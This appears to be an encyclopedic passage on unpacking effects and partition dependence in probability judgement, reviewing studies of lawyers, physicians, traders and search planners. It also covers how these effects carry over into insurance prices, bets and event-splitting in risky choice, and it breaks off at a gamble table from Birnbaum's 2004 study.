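# Unpacking effects in judgement and choice, and generalised probability models of them

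## Packed and unpacked descriptions of the same event

A packed description, such as "homicide", names an event without listing the possibilities it contains. An unpacked description, such as "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance", names the same event and lists some or all of those possibilities. An unpacking effect is a change in the probability people give to an event when its description is unpacked. In the homicide example, people who judge the unpacked description have tended to give the higher probability.

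Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s, mostly by asking people for numerical probabilities. It matters to the foundations of probability because the ordinary theory cannot account for it. That theory assigns probabilities to events, regardless of how a question describes them. Researchers disagree about whether explaining the effect requires a different theory of probability or only a better account of how people arrive at an answer.

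### Two hundred lawyers and one lawsuit

In the autumn of 1997 Paula Jones was suing President Bill Clinton for sexual harassment, and nobody knew how the case would end. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, put the question to 200 practising attorneys at a national meeting of the American Bar Association. The attorneys had a median of 17 years' experience, and 98% of them knew at least a little about the allegation. Each judged the probability of a single outcome, which chance picked from a set of six. Narens, in *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, reprints the median answers:

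| Outcome judged | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Judicial verdict | .20 |
| Outcome other than a judicial verdict | .75 |
| Settlement | .85 |
| Dismissal as a result of judicial action | .25 |
| Legislative grant of immunity to Clinton | .00 |
| Withdrawal of the claim by Jones | .19 |

The last four rows list the ways the case could end without a verdict. Their medians sum to 1.29, while the attorneys who judged "an outcome other than a judicial verdict" as one item gave it .75. With the verdict included, the medians for the five detailed outcomes sum to 1.49, although only one of them could happen. The two-way split between verdict and no verdict sums to .95, close to the correct total of 1.

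Medians do not have to add up, even when every person is consistent. Suppose one lawyer gives settlement 40% and withdrawal nothing, another gives settlement nothing and withdrawal 40%, and a third gives 40% to each. The median is then 40% for settlement, for withdrawal, and for "settlement or withdrawal". The categories may also overlap a little, since a plaintiff who settles normally drops her claim, but leaving out withdrawal altogether still gives a total of 1.10 against .75. One comparison in the table needs no addition. Settlement is one way of ending without a verdict, so no consistent lawyer can think it more probable than ending without a verdict, and the medians of a large group of consistent lawyers would keep that order. In the survey, the median was .85 for settlement and .75 for ending without a verdict. With only about 33 lawyers to a question, chance could account for some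 of that gap, though the gap ought to run the other way.

The survey was one of six studies, which also covered tort, custody and antitrust cases. In the first three, Fox and Birke tested whether the judged probabilities of an outcome and its opposite sum to 1, and whether those of finer divisions sum to more. In the next two, they tested whether judgements changed when a question listed the components of an outcome. In the sixth, attorneys advised on whether to accept a settlement offer. They were more inclined to advise rejecting it when the ways to win were spelled out, and accepting it when the ways to lose were.

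### What ordinary probability requires

The standard theory of probability, which goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933, starts with a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. An event is a set of outcomes, so "not a judicial verdict" is the set containing settlement, dismissal, immunity and withdrawal. A probability is a function that assigns a non-negative number to every event and 1 to the set of all outcomes. If two events are disjoint, meaning they share no outcomes, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, and that no part of an event is more probable than the whole event.

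One attorney may put the probability of settlement at .9 and another at .3 without either violating these rules. The experiments therefore test whether judgements are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. A one-off lawsuit has no agreed correct probability to check them against.

Description invariance is the rule that two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, identify it as an assumption of normative models, which specify how people ought to judge. These models do not state it as a separate axiom. It follows from representing events as sets, because two descriptions of the same event refer to the same set.

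Questions in this field usually set one possibility against another, as in "death from homicide, rather than accidental death". Here homicide is the focal hypothesis, the possibility whose probability the question asks for, and accidental death is the alternative hypothesis. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, summarise earlier findings that unpacking the focal hypothesis generally raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. The lawyers' questions had the same structure. An attorney who judged the probability of settlement was weighing it against all the other outcomes, which were not listed. For a colleague who judged dismissal, settlement was one of the unlisted outcomes. Under the classical rules, these differences in wording have no effect, and the probabilities should still add up.

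Most studies give the different descriptions to different people. Anyone who sees "homicide" and "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance" on the same page can see that they are the same thing and will probably answer alike, whatever they would have said about either one alone. Random assignment makes the groups' beliefs alike on average, so a difference larger than chance must come from the wording. This design can show inconsistency between groups, but not that any one person's judgements are inconsistent.

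Some experimenters ask the same people for all the related judgements and put other judgements in between. Koehler and colleagues had 115 Stanford students and staff guess the majors of students at a large state university, given one course that each student had taken. Every student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, so the four probabilities for any one course should have summed to 1. To avoid prompting participants to make their answers sum to 1, the experimenters scattered the sixteen questions and changed the student's first name from one major to the next. Only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 1 or less, which shows that individuals as well as groups give inconsistent judgements.

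### The implicit, explicit and total effects

The lawyers' survey set one judgement of a whole against several judgements of its parts. That comparison changes two things at once, since the parts are now named and people also judge them one at a time. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky separated the two in 1997 by putting a middle step between them, a single judgement of the description that lists the parts. Write J for a judged probability, H for the packed description (say "homicide"), and A and B for its two parts ("homicide by a stranger", "homicide by an acquaintance"). Then:

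- implicit effect = J(A or B) − J(H)
- explicit effect = J(A) + J(B) − J(A or B)
- total effect = J(A) + J(B) − J(H)

Adding the first two lines cancels J(A or B) and gives the third. In an invented example, people give "homicide" 20%, the listed description 24%, and the two parts 14% and 18% when they judge them separately. The implicit effect is then 4 points, the explicit effect 8 and the total 12.

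The survey measured only the total effect, which is .54 on the medians. No group of attorneys judged "settlement, dismissal, immunity or withdrawal" as one item, so it is unknown how much of the .54 comes from naming the possibilities (the implicit effect) and how much from judging them separately (the explicit effect). A total of zero would be ambiguous too, because the two effects can have opposite signs and cancel.

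The implicit effect is the cleaner test of description invariance because it compares two single answers to questions that differ only in wording. The explicit effect compares one answer with a sum of several, so any bias that shifts each answer is added once for every part. For instance, if people are reluctant to answer below 5%, their answers for an event split into twenty improbable parts could add up to 100% or more.

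Judgements are subadditive when the whole gets a lower probability than its parts taken together, or than its own unpacked description. They are superadditive when the whole gets a higher probability. With the signs used above, subadditive effects are positive and superadditive effects negative. The word "subadditive" confuses newcomers because subadditive judgements of a complete set of outcomes sum to more than 1. The prefix refers to the whole, which is judged less probable than its parts combined. As an example of superadditivity, Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that students thought "death from a natural cause" more probable than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". An unpacked description can name the same event without listing every case if it includes a catch-all such as "some other natural cause".

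Papers on these effects differ in their terminology in two ways. Support theory, the best-known account of the effects, defines implicit and explicit subadditivity in terms of support, the strength of evidence that a description brings to mind, rather than the probabilities that people state. Papers also differ in what they mean by "explicit". *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (Aerts, Beltran and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of whether the next American president will be a non-Democrat. Its implicit effect is the usual one, a comparison of "non-Democrat" with "Independent or Republican rather than Democrat". Its explicit effect involves a hypothetical question with three possible answers, Independent, Republican and Democrat, and is a comparison of the probability of "non-Democrat" with the sum for the first two. This is the total effect in the terms used above. Aerts and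 colleagues remark that explicit effects are generally stronger than implicit ones. On their definition, this follows arithmetically whenever the implicit effect and the explicit effect in Rottenstreich and Tversky's sense have the same sign.

### Why dropping additivity is not enough

An obvious response to the lawyers' numbers is to keep events as sets and give up the rule that their probabilities add. Theories of this kind existed long before the survey. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions (1976), evidence can favour a set of possibilities without favouring any one member of it, so belief in the whole may exceed the summed beliefs in the parts. Koehler and colleagues point out that Shafer's theory therefore implies totals of 1 or less, whereas people give totals above 1.

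One could choose a function that bends the other way. Without additivity or the rule that a part cannot be more probable than the whole, a function can give .85 to the set that contains only settlement and .75 to the larger set that contains settlement and three other outcomes. Such a function can reproduce any total effect, because the numbers it has to match belong to different sets.

A model in which judged probability depends only on the event described cannot reproduce an implicit unpacking effect of any size. Let E(d) be the event that a description d names, and suppose that the judged probability of d is f(E(d)) for some function f. "Homicide" and "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance" name the same event, so f gives both the same value, and the predicted implicit effect is exactly zero. This holds whether or not f is additive, assigns 1 to the certain event, or returns single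 numbers rather than ranges. It also holds for quantum probability, as long as both descriptions correspond to one quantum event and people answer one question about it.

A defender of ordinary probability can reply that the list changes what the reader believes. Someone judging the chance that a trial will end without a guilty verdict may not think of a hung jury until the question mentions one. This is plausible as psychology, but it means that readers of the two wordings use different functions f, and the classical theory gives no reason for the change. A hung jury was already in the set of outcomes, and being reminded of it is not evidence that it will happen, unless the reader takes the mention as a hint. So the description still affects the judgement, through the choice of f.

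Any model of the implicit effect therefore has to assign its numbers to something finer than events. Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), assigned them to descriptions, and wrote that their findings were "contrary to both classical and revisionist models of belief". The revisionist models are non-additive theories such as Shafer's. Narens separates what a description means from the mental representation a person builds in order to judge it. "Homicide" and its unpacked version mean the same thing, in that they are logically equivalent, but they can have different representations, and the judgement depends on the representation. Aerts and colleagues assign the probability to the way the question is asked. They treat the packed and unpacked questions as two different measurements on the same state of mind, each of which may have its own rule for producing an answer.

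All of these moves make an implicit effect possible, but without further restrictions they let every wording have its own number, so no pattern of answers could count against the model. A testable theory must limit how far, and in which direction, the numbers for two descriptions of one event may differ. Tversky and Koehler's restriction is that unpacking a description never lowers its support, but the students' answers about asthma and the flu are evidence against it.

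## Experiments in which more detail raises judged probability

### The car that would not start

Engineers often draw a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways in which a complex system could fail. A tree contains only the failures its makers thought of, so it may end in a branch for everything else. *Fault Trees* (Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, 1978) reports experiments on how the layout of a tree affects its readers. The best-known experiment concerned a car that fails to start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives its figures.

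One group of college students saw a full tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a tree missing three of the named branches. The instructions said the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students divided 100 starting failures among the branches they saw. The table gives their average answers in per cent.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief (29) | Tree without battery, fuel and engine (26) |
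|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Consistent figure for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The last row adds the full-tree group's figures for the pruned branches to its figure for "all other problems". On a pruned tree, "all other problems" covers all those failures, so it should have received the same total. It received 14.0% instead of 46.8% on one tree, and 22.7% instead of 61.1% on the other. These shortfalls of 33 and 38 points are total effects, because each compares one judgement of a packed description with separate judgements of its parts. The missing probability went to the branches still shown.

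The experiment was also run on professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full tree gave 44.1% to starting, ignition, mischief and "other" combined, and the 16 whose tree lacked the first three gave 21.5% to "all other problems". That is about half of what they should have given it, whereas students with the same tree gave it less than a third, so Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. The groups were small enough, though, that the difference between mechanics and students could be chance.

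A weakness of the design is that the answers must add up to 100. Someone who knew nothing about cars and split the failures evenly among the listed branches would give any four branches of the full tree a total of 57%, and "all other problems" on a pruned tree 25%. The difference is 32 points, about what the students showed. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, use the name partition dependence for the wider phenomenon in which the way information is divided into categories influences the probabilities people give. The students did know something about cars, since they blamed the battery five times as often as mischief, but they may have started from an even split.

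Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three other possible explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Because each person gave only one answer, this comes closer to an implicit effect. In the 1978 paper, adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches made only small differences, but showing one branch as two raised its perceived importance. Judging the pieces separately seems to have affected people's judgements more than seeing extra detail did, and later experiments that measured the two effects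 separately found something similar.

### Causes of death

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* contains the most familiar example. People put the probability that a death was due to "natural causes" at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately. They gave the two named diseases 18% and 22%, and the remaining causes 33%. These add up to 73%, which is 15 points, or about a quarter, higher than the estimate for "natural causes" as a whole.

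Later papers sometimes describe this example as if people had judged the whole list at once. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, writes that people estimate a higher chance of dying from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than from any natural cause. That would be an implicit effect, whereas the 73% is the sum of three separate answers.

Tversky and Koehler asked for the probability that a single death had a given cause, and also for its frequency, meaning the share of a large number of deaths with that cause. In both versions, the estimate for the whole was lower than the sum of the estimates for its parts, but the gap was smaller for frequencies. This may be because people can more easily picture a population as groups nested inside one another than they can a single death. The difference matters because someone who simply reported fixed beliefs about causes of death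 should give the same answer to both questions.

### Physicians, traders, auditors and search planners

Students have little reason to think hard about causes of death, and a natural hope is that people who judge probabilities for a living do better. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tried this with 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. The physicians read about a 67-year-old retired farmer who was in hospital after a heart attack without complications. Each judged one of four outcomes, assigned at random:

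| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dying during this admission | 14% |
| Surviving the admission but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Surviving for more than ten years | 69% |

One of the four outcomes has to happen, so nobody needed to judge the probability of the whole, which is 100%. The averages sum to 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%), so the total effect is 64 points. Each group's average was also higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature.

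The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had less reason to take a question about death within a year as a hint that death was a real danger. The researchers also gave the case to 149 fourth-year medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive his stay in hospital, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. The sum would have been well over 100% if people inflated whatever a question asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overestimate what a question specifies, at the expense of whatever it leaves unspecified.

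The same numbers would appear if each answer fell partway between the person's real estimate and 50%, an even split between the named outcome and everything else. For an outcome and its opposite, the two shifts would cancel and the answers would still sum to 100%. With four outcomes, the even splits sum to 200%, so any shift towards them would push the total above 100%. The experiment cannot distinguish this mechanism from the neglect of unspecified outcomes.

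Redelmeier and colleagues also ran the fault-tree design, on 59 house officers (junior hospital doctors) at Stanford. The case was a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave those three and "none of the above" 69% together, a total effect of 19 points. Pain there is the textbook sign of appendicitis, so the doctors can hardly have needed reminding of it, although the list may have made it more prominent. The longer list also cut gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%. An even split among the options would have given it a third of the probability on the short list and a sixth on the long one, so partition dependence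 is a serious rival explanation here too.

In a last experiment, 148 Toronto medical students read a case about a journalist with lupus, a fever and a headache. One version ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. The other also named four more serious conditions, among them bleeding around the brain. A CAT scan of the head seemed worthwhile to 20% of students who read the first version and 32% of those who read the second. The students did not give probabilities, so the experiment does not directly measure any of the three effects, and they may have read the longer list as a colleague's opinion. The result still suggests that wording could affect care.

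Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, studied professional options traders, who get faster feedback than experts in hospitals do. The traders priced gambles with known odds at their expected value, so they could handle probabilities well enough when given them. Narens reports that they also judged the chance that Microsoft's share price would close within a given range on a particular future date. Their judgements summed to about .98 when the experimenters divided the possible prices into two ranges, and to about 1.50 with four. The four-range sum is another total effect against certainty, of about 50 points. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because a trader who considers one range of prices knows that the others exist.

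Experienced staff at large international accounting firms showed a similar pattern when they judged possible events at an audit client. Unpacking one hypothesis into four more than doubled its perceived likelihood, an increase best read as a total effect.

Hill interviewed 32 men at a search and rescue conference, all trained in planning searches for people lost in the wilderness. Planners routinely assign a probability to each segment of the search area, and to the "rest of the world" outside it. Hill showed them a map with a marked area of 29 square kilometres where a deer hunter had gone missing. Every planner first judged the chance that the hunter was inside the area and the chance that he was outside. Half then judged the chances for five segments of the area one at a time, and the other half judged the chances for five places where he could have left it. Finally, everyone judged "inside"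 and "outside" again.

Both total effects were large. Planners who had put "inside" at 82% gave its five segments a total of 107%. Planners who had put "outside" at 19% gave the five ways of getting there a total of 72%, nearly four times as much. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total than they had given the whole. This matters in the search for a missing hunter because Hill regards the person leaving the area, and the search expanding too late, as the most common reason for failing to find someone in reasonable time.

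The second judgement of the whole moved much less. Planners who had gone through the segments raised "inside" from 81% to 85%, and those who had gone through the exits raised "outside" from 19% to 22%. The two groups' changes in "outside" differed by a statistically significant amount, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised the probability of the event they had just unpacked. More experienced planners were no less likely to do so. Eight of the 16 raised it, against 3 of the 16 others, a difference that could be chance. This is close to an implicit effect, but the planners answered the packed question twice and never judged the list as one item. People who have just given a number may also be reluctant to contradict it.

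### Naming the parts and judging them separately

Rottenstreich and Tversky's *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997) adds a single judgement of the whole list, which these experiments lack. Its 165 student participants judged the probability that a death was a homicide. The experimenters divided homicides by who committed them for one comparison and by time of day for another.

| Judgement | Stranger or acquaintance | Day or night |
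|---|---|---|
| "Homicide" | .20 | .20 |
| Both parts in one description | .25 | .20 |
| Each part separately | .15 and .15 | .10 and .21 |
| Implicit effect | .05 | .00 |
| Explicit effect | .05 | .11 |
| Total effect | .10 | .11 |

The two total effects are almost equal, but the list contributed to only one of them. When the list named killers, half of the total effect came from the list and half from judging the parts separately. When it named times of day, the whole effect came from judging the parts separately. Measuring only the totals would not have revealed this difference.

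The two lists probably had different effects because they give a reader different things to think about. According to Koehler and colleagues, a list could raise a judgement by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked, or by making possibilities they already had in mind more prominent. "Homicide by an acquaintance" can bring family quarrels and jealous partners to the mind of someone who had been picturing a robbery. "By day or by night" suggests no new kind of killing, and a reader can easily put the two halves back together into plain "homicide", which would explain the zero effect. Because the second list is just as detailed as the first, this result is also a reason to doubt that detail by itself has any effect.

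Students judged the probability of homicide at night to be .21 and that of homicide at any time to be .20, so those who judged the night-time part left almost no probability for homicide in daylight. The one-point difference means nothing by itself, but the closeness of the two figures matters because students put daytime homicide at .10 when they judged it separately.

Rottenstreich and Tversky also used the presidential election item that Aerts and colleagues discuss, in which "Independent or Republican" unpacks "non-Democrat". The list might remind people of the Independent, because many who hear "not a Democrat" will think only of a Republican. Judging the parts separately also changes the alternative hypothesis. Someone who judges "Independent or Republican" weighs it against a Democrat, while someone who judges "Republican" weighs it against everybody else and may forget the Independent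 there too. The explicit effect can therefore include an omission from the alternative hypothesis as well as any change in how people see the focal one. "Independent or Republican" and "non-Democrat" are not perfectly equivalent, since a candidate of a smaller party is neither a Republican nor, strictly, an Independent. But this difference works against the effect, because a strict reader should judge the list slightly less probable than the packed description.

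Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, recount another item in which people read a short account of a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median was higher, which is a clean implicit unpacking effect.

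### How large and how reliable each effect is

The total effect appears wherever researchers have divided an event into three or more parts and asked about each part separately. *The unpacking effect in decision making and judgment* (2015), a review of about 20 years of research, calls it robust across cultures and in fields that include medicine, economics and the law. The review defines unpacking as a comparison between a whole and the sum of parts that people evaluated one at a time, so its conclusion applies to the total effect. According to Narens, there is sizable and robust evidence that a whole or a list gets less support than its separate parts, but "much weaker" evidence that a packed description gets less support than the corresponding list.

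The size of the total effect depends on what people judge. The judged probabilities of the parts added up to about 1.3 times that of the whole for natural causes, 1.5 times for homicide and nearly four times for the hunter who had left the search area. The ratio tends to be largest when the whole is improbable, as one would expect if people overestimate each small possibility by a few percentage points. According to the 2015 review, the effect also depends on the number of parts, the use of frequencies and the event's distance in time, among other things.

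Evidence that fits all the possibilities also raises the total of their judged probabilities. In the study of college majors by Koehler and colleagues, totals were higher for statistics and Western civilization, the two courses typical of a social science student, than for French literature and physics. A separate group of 46 students had rated how closely each course was related to each major, on a scale from 0 to 10. Statistics scored between 6.2 and 8.7 for the four social sciences, and French literature between 1.7 and 3.5. A course that suited every major raised the average answer for all of them, although it gave no major an advantage over the others. Giving people another task while they judge also raises totals further above 100%.

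Much of the explicit effect may come from judgements near zero. *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1999) reports that judged probabilities are subadditive at the boundaries and additive away from them. A possibility therefore adds more to the judged probability when it is the first one listed than when it joins others. In the homicide data, homicide at night is judged at .21 on its own, but adding it to homicide by day raises the judgement only from .10 to .20. Testing whether later additions are all the same size would require a third category of homicide. If they are, the explicit effect depends chiefly on how many times people have to start from zero, and it will grow with the number of separate questions.

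The explicit effect is therefore reliable, and it occurred in both homicide comparisons, with sizes of 5 and 11 points. It is hard to interpret because a preference for 50%, an aversion to very small numbers, or neglect of the alternatives would each produce it. The studies of professionals cannot be used to confirm its size because nobody in them judged the list as a single item.

The implicit effect is smaller and depends on the list. The estimates above range from zero, for times of day, to 5 points, for killers. The planners showed an effect of 3 or 4 points, though they answered the packed question twice. Koehler and colleagues had participants circle 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, so 5 points is a single step on their scale. Establishing an effect of that size takes large groups.

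Recent work by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai suggests why the estimates vary. They ran four experiments with 1,115 participants, in which every unpacked description gave a few examples and ended with a catch-all. One asked about the chance that an Italian businessman would travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", while another version named the more diverse Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The examples in the two versions were matched for how typical they were and how strongly they supported the event. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse. In a pilot with 86 participants and 12 events, a third group read packed descriptions, which had no examples. Its average fell between the other two, so diverse lists raised the judgement relative to the packed description and similar lists lowered it. This order is only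 suggestive, because the pilot was small and the researchers had made no prediction about the packed group. It is still consistent with the homicide result, in which a list raised the answer when it pointed to different kinds of case and had no effect when it pointed to the same cases at different hours.

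## Unpacking in bets, insurance and other choices

People who bet or buy insurance can lose money by being careless, unlike the people who judged homicides and college majors, so they have more reason to think hard. They also name a price or make a choice instead of stating a probability. Both differences could weaken the unpacking effect, so researchers have looked for it in what people pay and choose.

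### Insurance against terrorism and against any cause

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people how much they would pay for various policies. In the best-known comparison, people offered more for flight life insurance covering death from terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause. The second policy pays out whenever the first does, and in many other cases too, so it cannot be worth less. The attorneys' medians had the same flaw, since the median for settlement was higher than the median for "an outcome other than a judicial verdict", which includes settlement.

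People also said they would pay more for insurance that covers hospitalisation for "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covers it "for any reason". This is an implicit unpacking effect in money, because people give a single price for each description. The list is, if anything, the narrower description, since it leaves out childbirth.

A traveller might pay extra for terrorism cover out of dread, without thinking terrorism more probable than death from all causes. Dread doesn't explain the hospital result well, because the list names nothing especially frightening. The larger weakness is that both choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by overpaying. Johnson and colleagues also give examples from real insurance markets that suggest the same effects, but these lack the controls of an experiment.

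Property insurance has moved from unpacked to packed descriptions. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, recount that insurers once covered only the causes a policy named, and later covered every cause except those it excluded. Before 11 September 2001 terrorism was not among the exclusions, so many insurers had to pay for the attacks. They had sold terrorism cover for years without charging for it separately. However, they had a reason unrelated to the packed wording, since the industry thought such events too improbable to affect premiums.

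### From a judged probability to a price

The standard explanation of how wording can affect a price is the two-stage model, which Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, tested. A person first judges the probability P(A) of an event A, and then a weighting function w turns that probability into a decision weight, the number that determines how much the event counts in the choice. A bet that pays x if A happens, and nothing otherwise, has the value

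V(x, A) = v(x) × w[P(A)]

where v(x) is the value the person places on the prize. Wording enters through P, which depends on how the bet describes the event.

The weighting function comes from choices with stated odds. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, report that the median person found a 5% chance of $100 as good as $14 in cash, and a 95% chance as good as $78. People overweight small chances and underweight large ones, so the curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. Tversky and Wakker show one typical curve, fitted to the median answers of 40 people:

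w(p) = 0.77p^0.69 / (0.77p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)

The homicide judgements from the previous section show what this does to a bet. Suppose that a bet pays $100 if a death was a homicide, and that the person values money in proportion to its amount. (A person who cares less about each extra dollar would offer less throughout.)

| Description in the bet | Judged probability | Decision weight | Price |
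|---|---|---|---|
| "Homicide" | .20 | .23 | $23 |
| "Homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance" | .25 | .27 | $27 |
| Two separate bets, one on each part | .15 and .15 | .19 and .19 | $38 in all |

The 5-point implicit effect becomes a difference of $4, because the curve is flatter between .20 and .25. The explicit effect was also 5 points, but it becomes $11, because each separate bet is priced from zero, where the curve is steepest. Prices can therefore exaggerate the total effect. Even a consistent judge, who gave each part .10 and the whole .20, would pay $29 for the two separate bets and $23 for the single one.

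Subadditive prices can come from the weighting function as well as from judged probabilities, so a researcher who wants to attribute them to judgement has to rule out the weighting function. Fox and colleagues come close to doing this in their study of options traders. The traders accurately priced gambles with stated odds, which implies that their weighting function was roughly a straight line, and a straight line adds no subadditivity. Their prices for bets on future share values still violated expected utility theory, the classical theory of choice, and showed extra weight near impossibility and certainty. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the subadditivity of the traders' judged probabilities.

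### Fifty basketball fans

Most people's weighting functions are not straight, but Fox and Tversky found a way to test the two-stage model on such people without estimating the curve. During the 1995 professional basketball playoffs, 50 fans judged the probability that a given team, division or conference would win the championship. They also priced bets on the same events, and bets with known odds on drawing a poker chip from an urn. The model predicts that a fan who gives a team a 30% chance will price a bet on that team the same as a 30% bet on the urn, so the test needs only the fan's own answers.

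The fans also rated how strong the teams were, a question that involves neither probability nor money. Because the same people gave strength ratings, probabilities and prices, we can trace the steps from an impression of a team to a price.

Under the classical theory, by contrast, a risk-averse person with consistent beliefs pays no more for a bet than its expected value, the prize multiplied by its probability. The probabilities of all the possible winners sum to 1, so the prices of bets on all of them sum to no more than the prize. Fox and Tversky call this the partition inequality. The fans' prices violated it and agreed with the two-stage model.

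In a second study, on movements of indicators in a simulated economy, all participants had the same information and the researchers could compare judgements with actual probabilities. When the researchers divided the possibilities in two, the judged probabilities nearly summed to 1 and the prices satisfied the partition inequality. With finer divisions, the judgements were subadditive and the inequality reversed. That the prices violated the inequality under the same divisions that made the judgements subadditive is good evidence that one causes the other, though the weighting function's steepness near zero would also raise the prices as the number of bets grew.

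Prices may reflect more than belief, however. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who consider themselves knowledgeable prefer to bet on their own judgement over a chance event they think equally probable, and pay a significant premium to do so. Basketball fans consider themselves knowledgeable, and a small premium on every team would add up in the same way as an inflated probability. Fox and Tversky discuss an extension of the model that allows for this preference. A more basic objection is that some choices may not involve judging probability at all. *Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment* reports experiments suggesting that in many situations people use ad hoc rules instead, and so skip the first stage of the two-stage model.

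### Splitting an event with a known probability

In the basketball bets, unpacking could work by changing what people believed. Economists have found a similar effect in gambles where the experimenter states every probability, so people don't have to judge them. In this event-splitting effect, dividing one winning event into two with the same prize makes the gamble more attractive.

Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, illustrate the procedure with a choice between option A, which pays 20 with a probability of 40%, and option B, which pays 15 with a probability of 60%. The participant sees a table with a column for each of the two states. The experimenter can split the 40% column into columns of 10% and 30%, both of which pay 20 under A. This makes A look better, although the options are the same.

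Economists came across the effect while testing regret theory, which says that people compare what they win with what the other option would have paid in the same state. The theory implies a juxtaposition effect, in which choices depend on which prizes appear side by side in the table, and early experiments seemed to confirm it. In *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1993) credit Stephen Davies with suggesting that their own earlier experiments had revealed a different effect. Rearranging the prizes had also changed the number of columns in which an option won, and when Starmer and Sugden separated the two changes, the number of columns explained most of the result. Steven Humphrey's *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995) confirmed this for gambles with complete and incomplete information.

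Event splitting does not explain every anomaly in these experiments. Regret theory also allows for cyclical choices, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Humphrey (2001), in *Non-Transitive Choice*, observed cycles that event splitting could not have produced and that seemed to depend partly on how the problem was presented.

The weighting function offers a simple explanation of event splitting if people apply it to each column separately. On Tversky and Wakker's curve, a single 40% chance has a weight of .37, while chances of 10% and 30% have weights of .14 and .30, which sum to .44. But prospect theory, the source of the weighting function, rules out weighting columns separately when their prizes are identical. The original 1979 version assumed that most people first add the chances of identical prizes, and the later version, cumulative prospect theory, builds this addition into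 its formula. Prospect theory therefore has the same problem with split columns that non-additive theories have with "homicide".

Splitting a column in which A wins and B pays nothing lists both A's prize and B's zero twice, so people may be avoiding the extra zero instead of welcoming the extra prize. Humphrey (2001), in *Are Event-Splitting Effects Actually Boundary Effects?*, held the number of zeros constant and still found event-splitting effects, which supports the extra-prize explanation. The effects were less general than in earlier experiments, however, and Humphrey concludes that an aversion to zeros was partly responsible for the earlier ones.

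### Splitting, format and position

The studies by Starmer and Sugden and by Humphrey compared different groups of people, a weakness that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce pointed out. Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles*, gave the same people both versions of a choice, in four studies with 3,440 participants in all. One of the choices was between these gambles:

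| Gamble | Chances and prizes |
|---|---|
| I | 5% for $12, 5% for $14, 90% for $96 |
| J | 10% for $12, 5% for $90, 85% for $96 |

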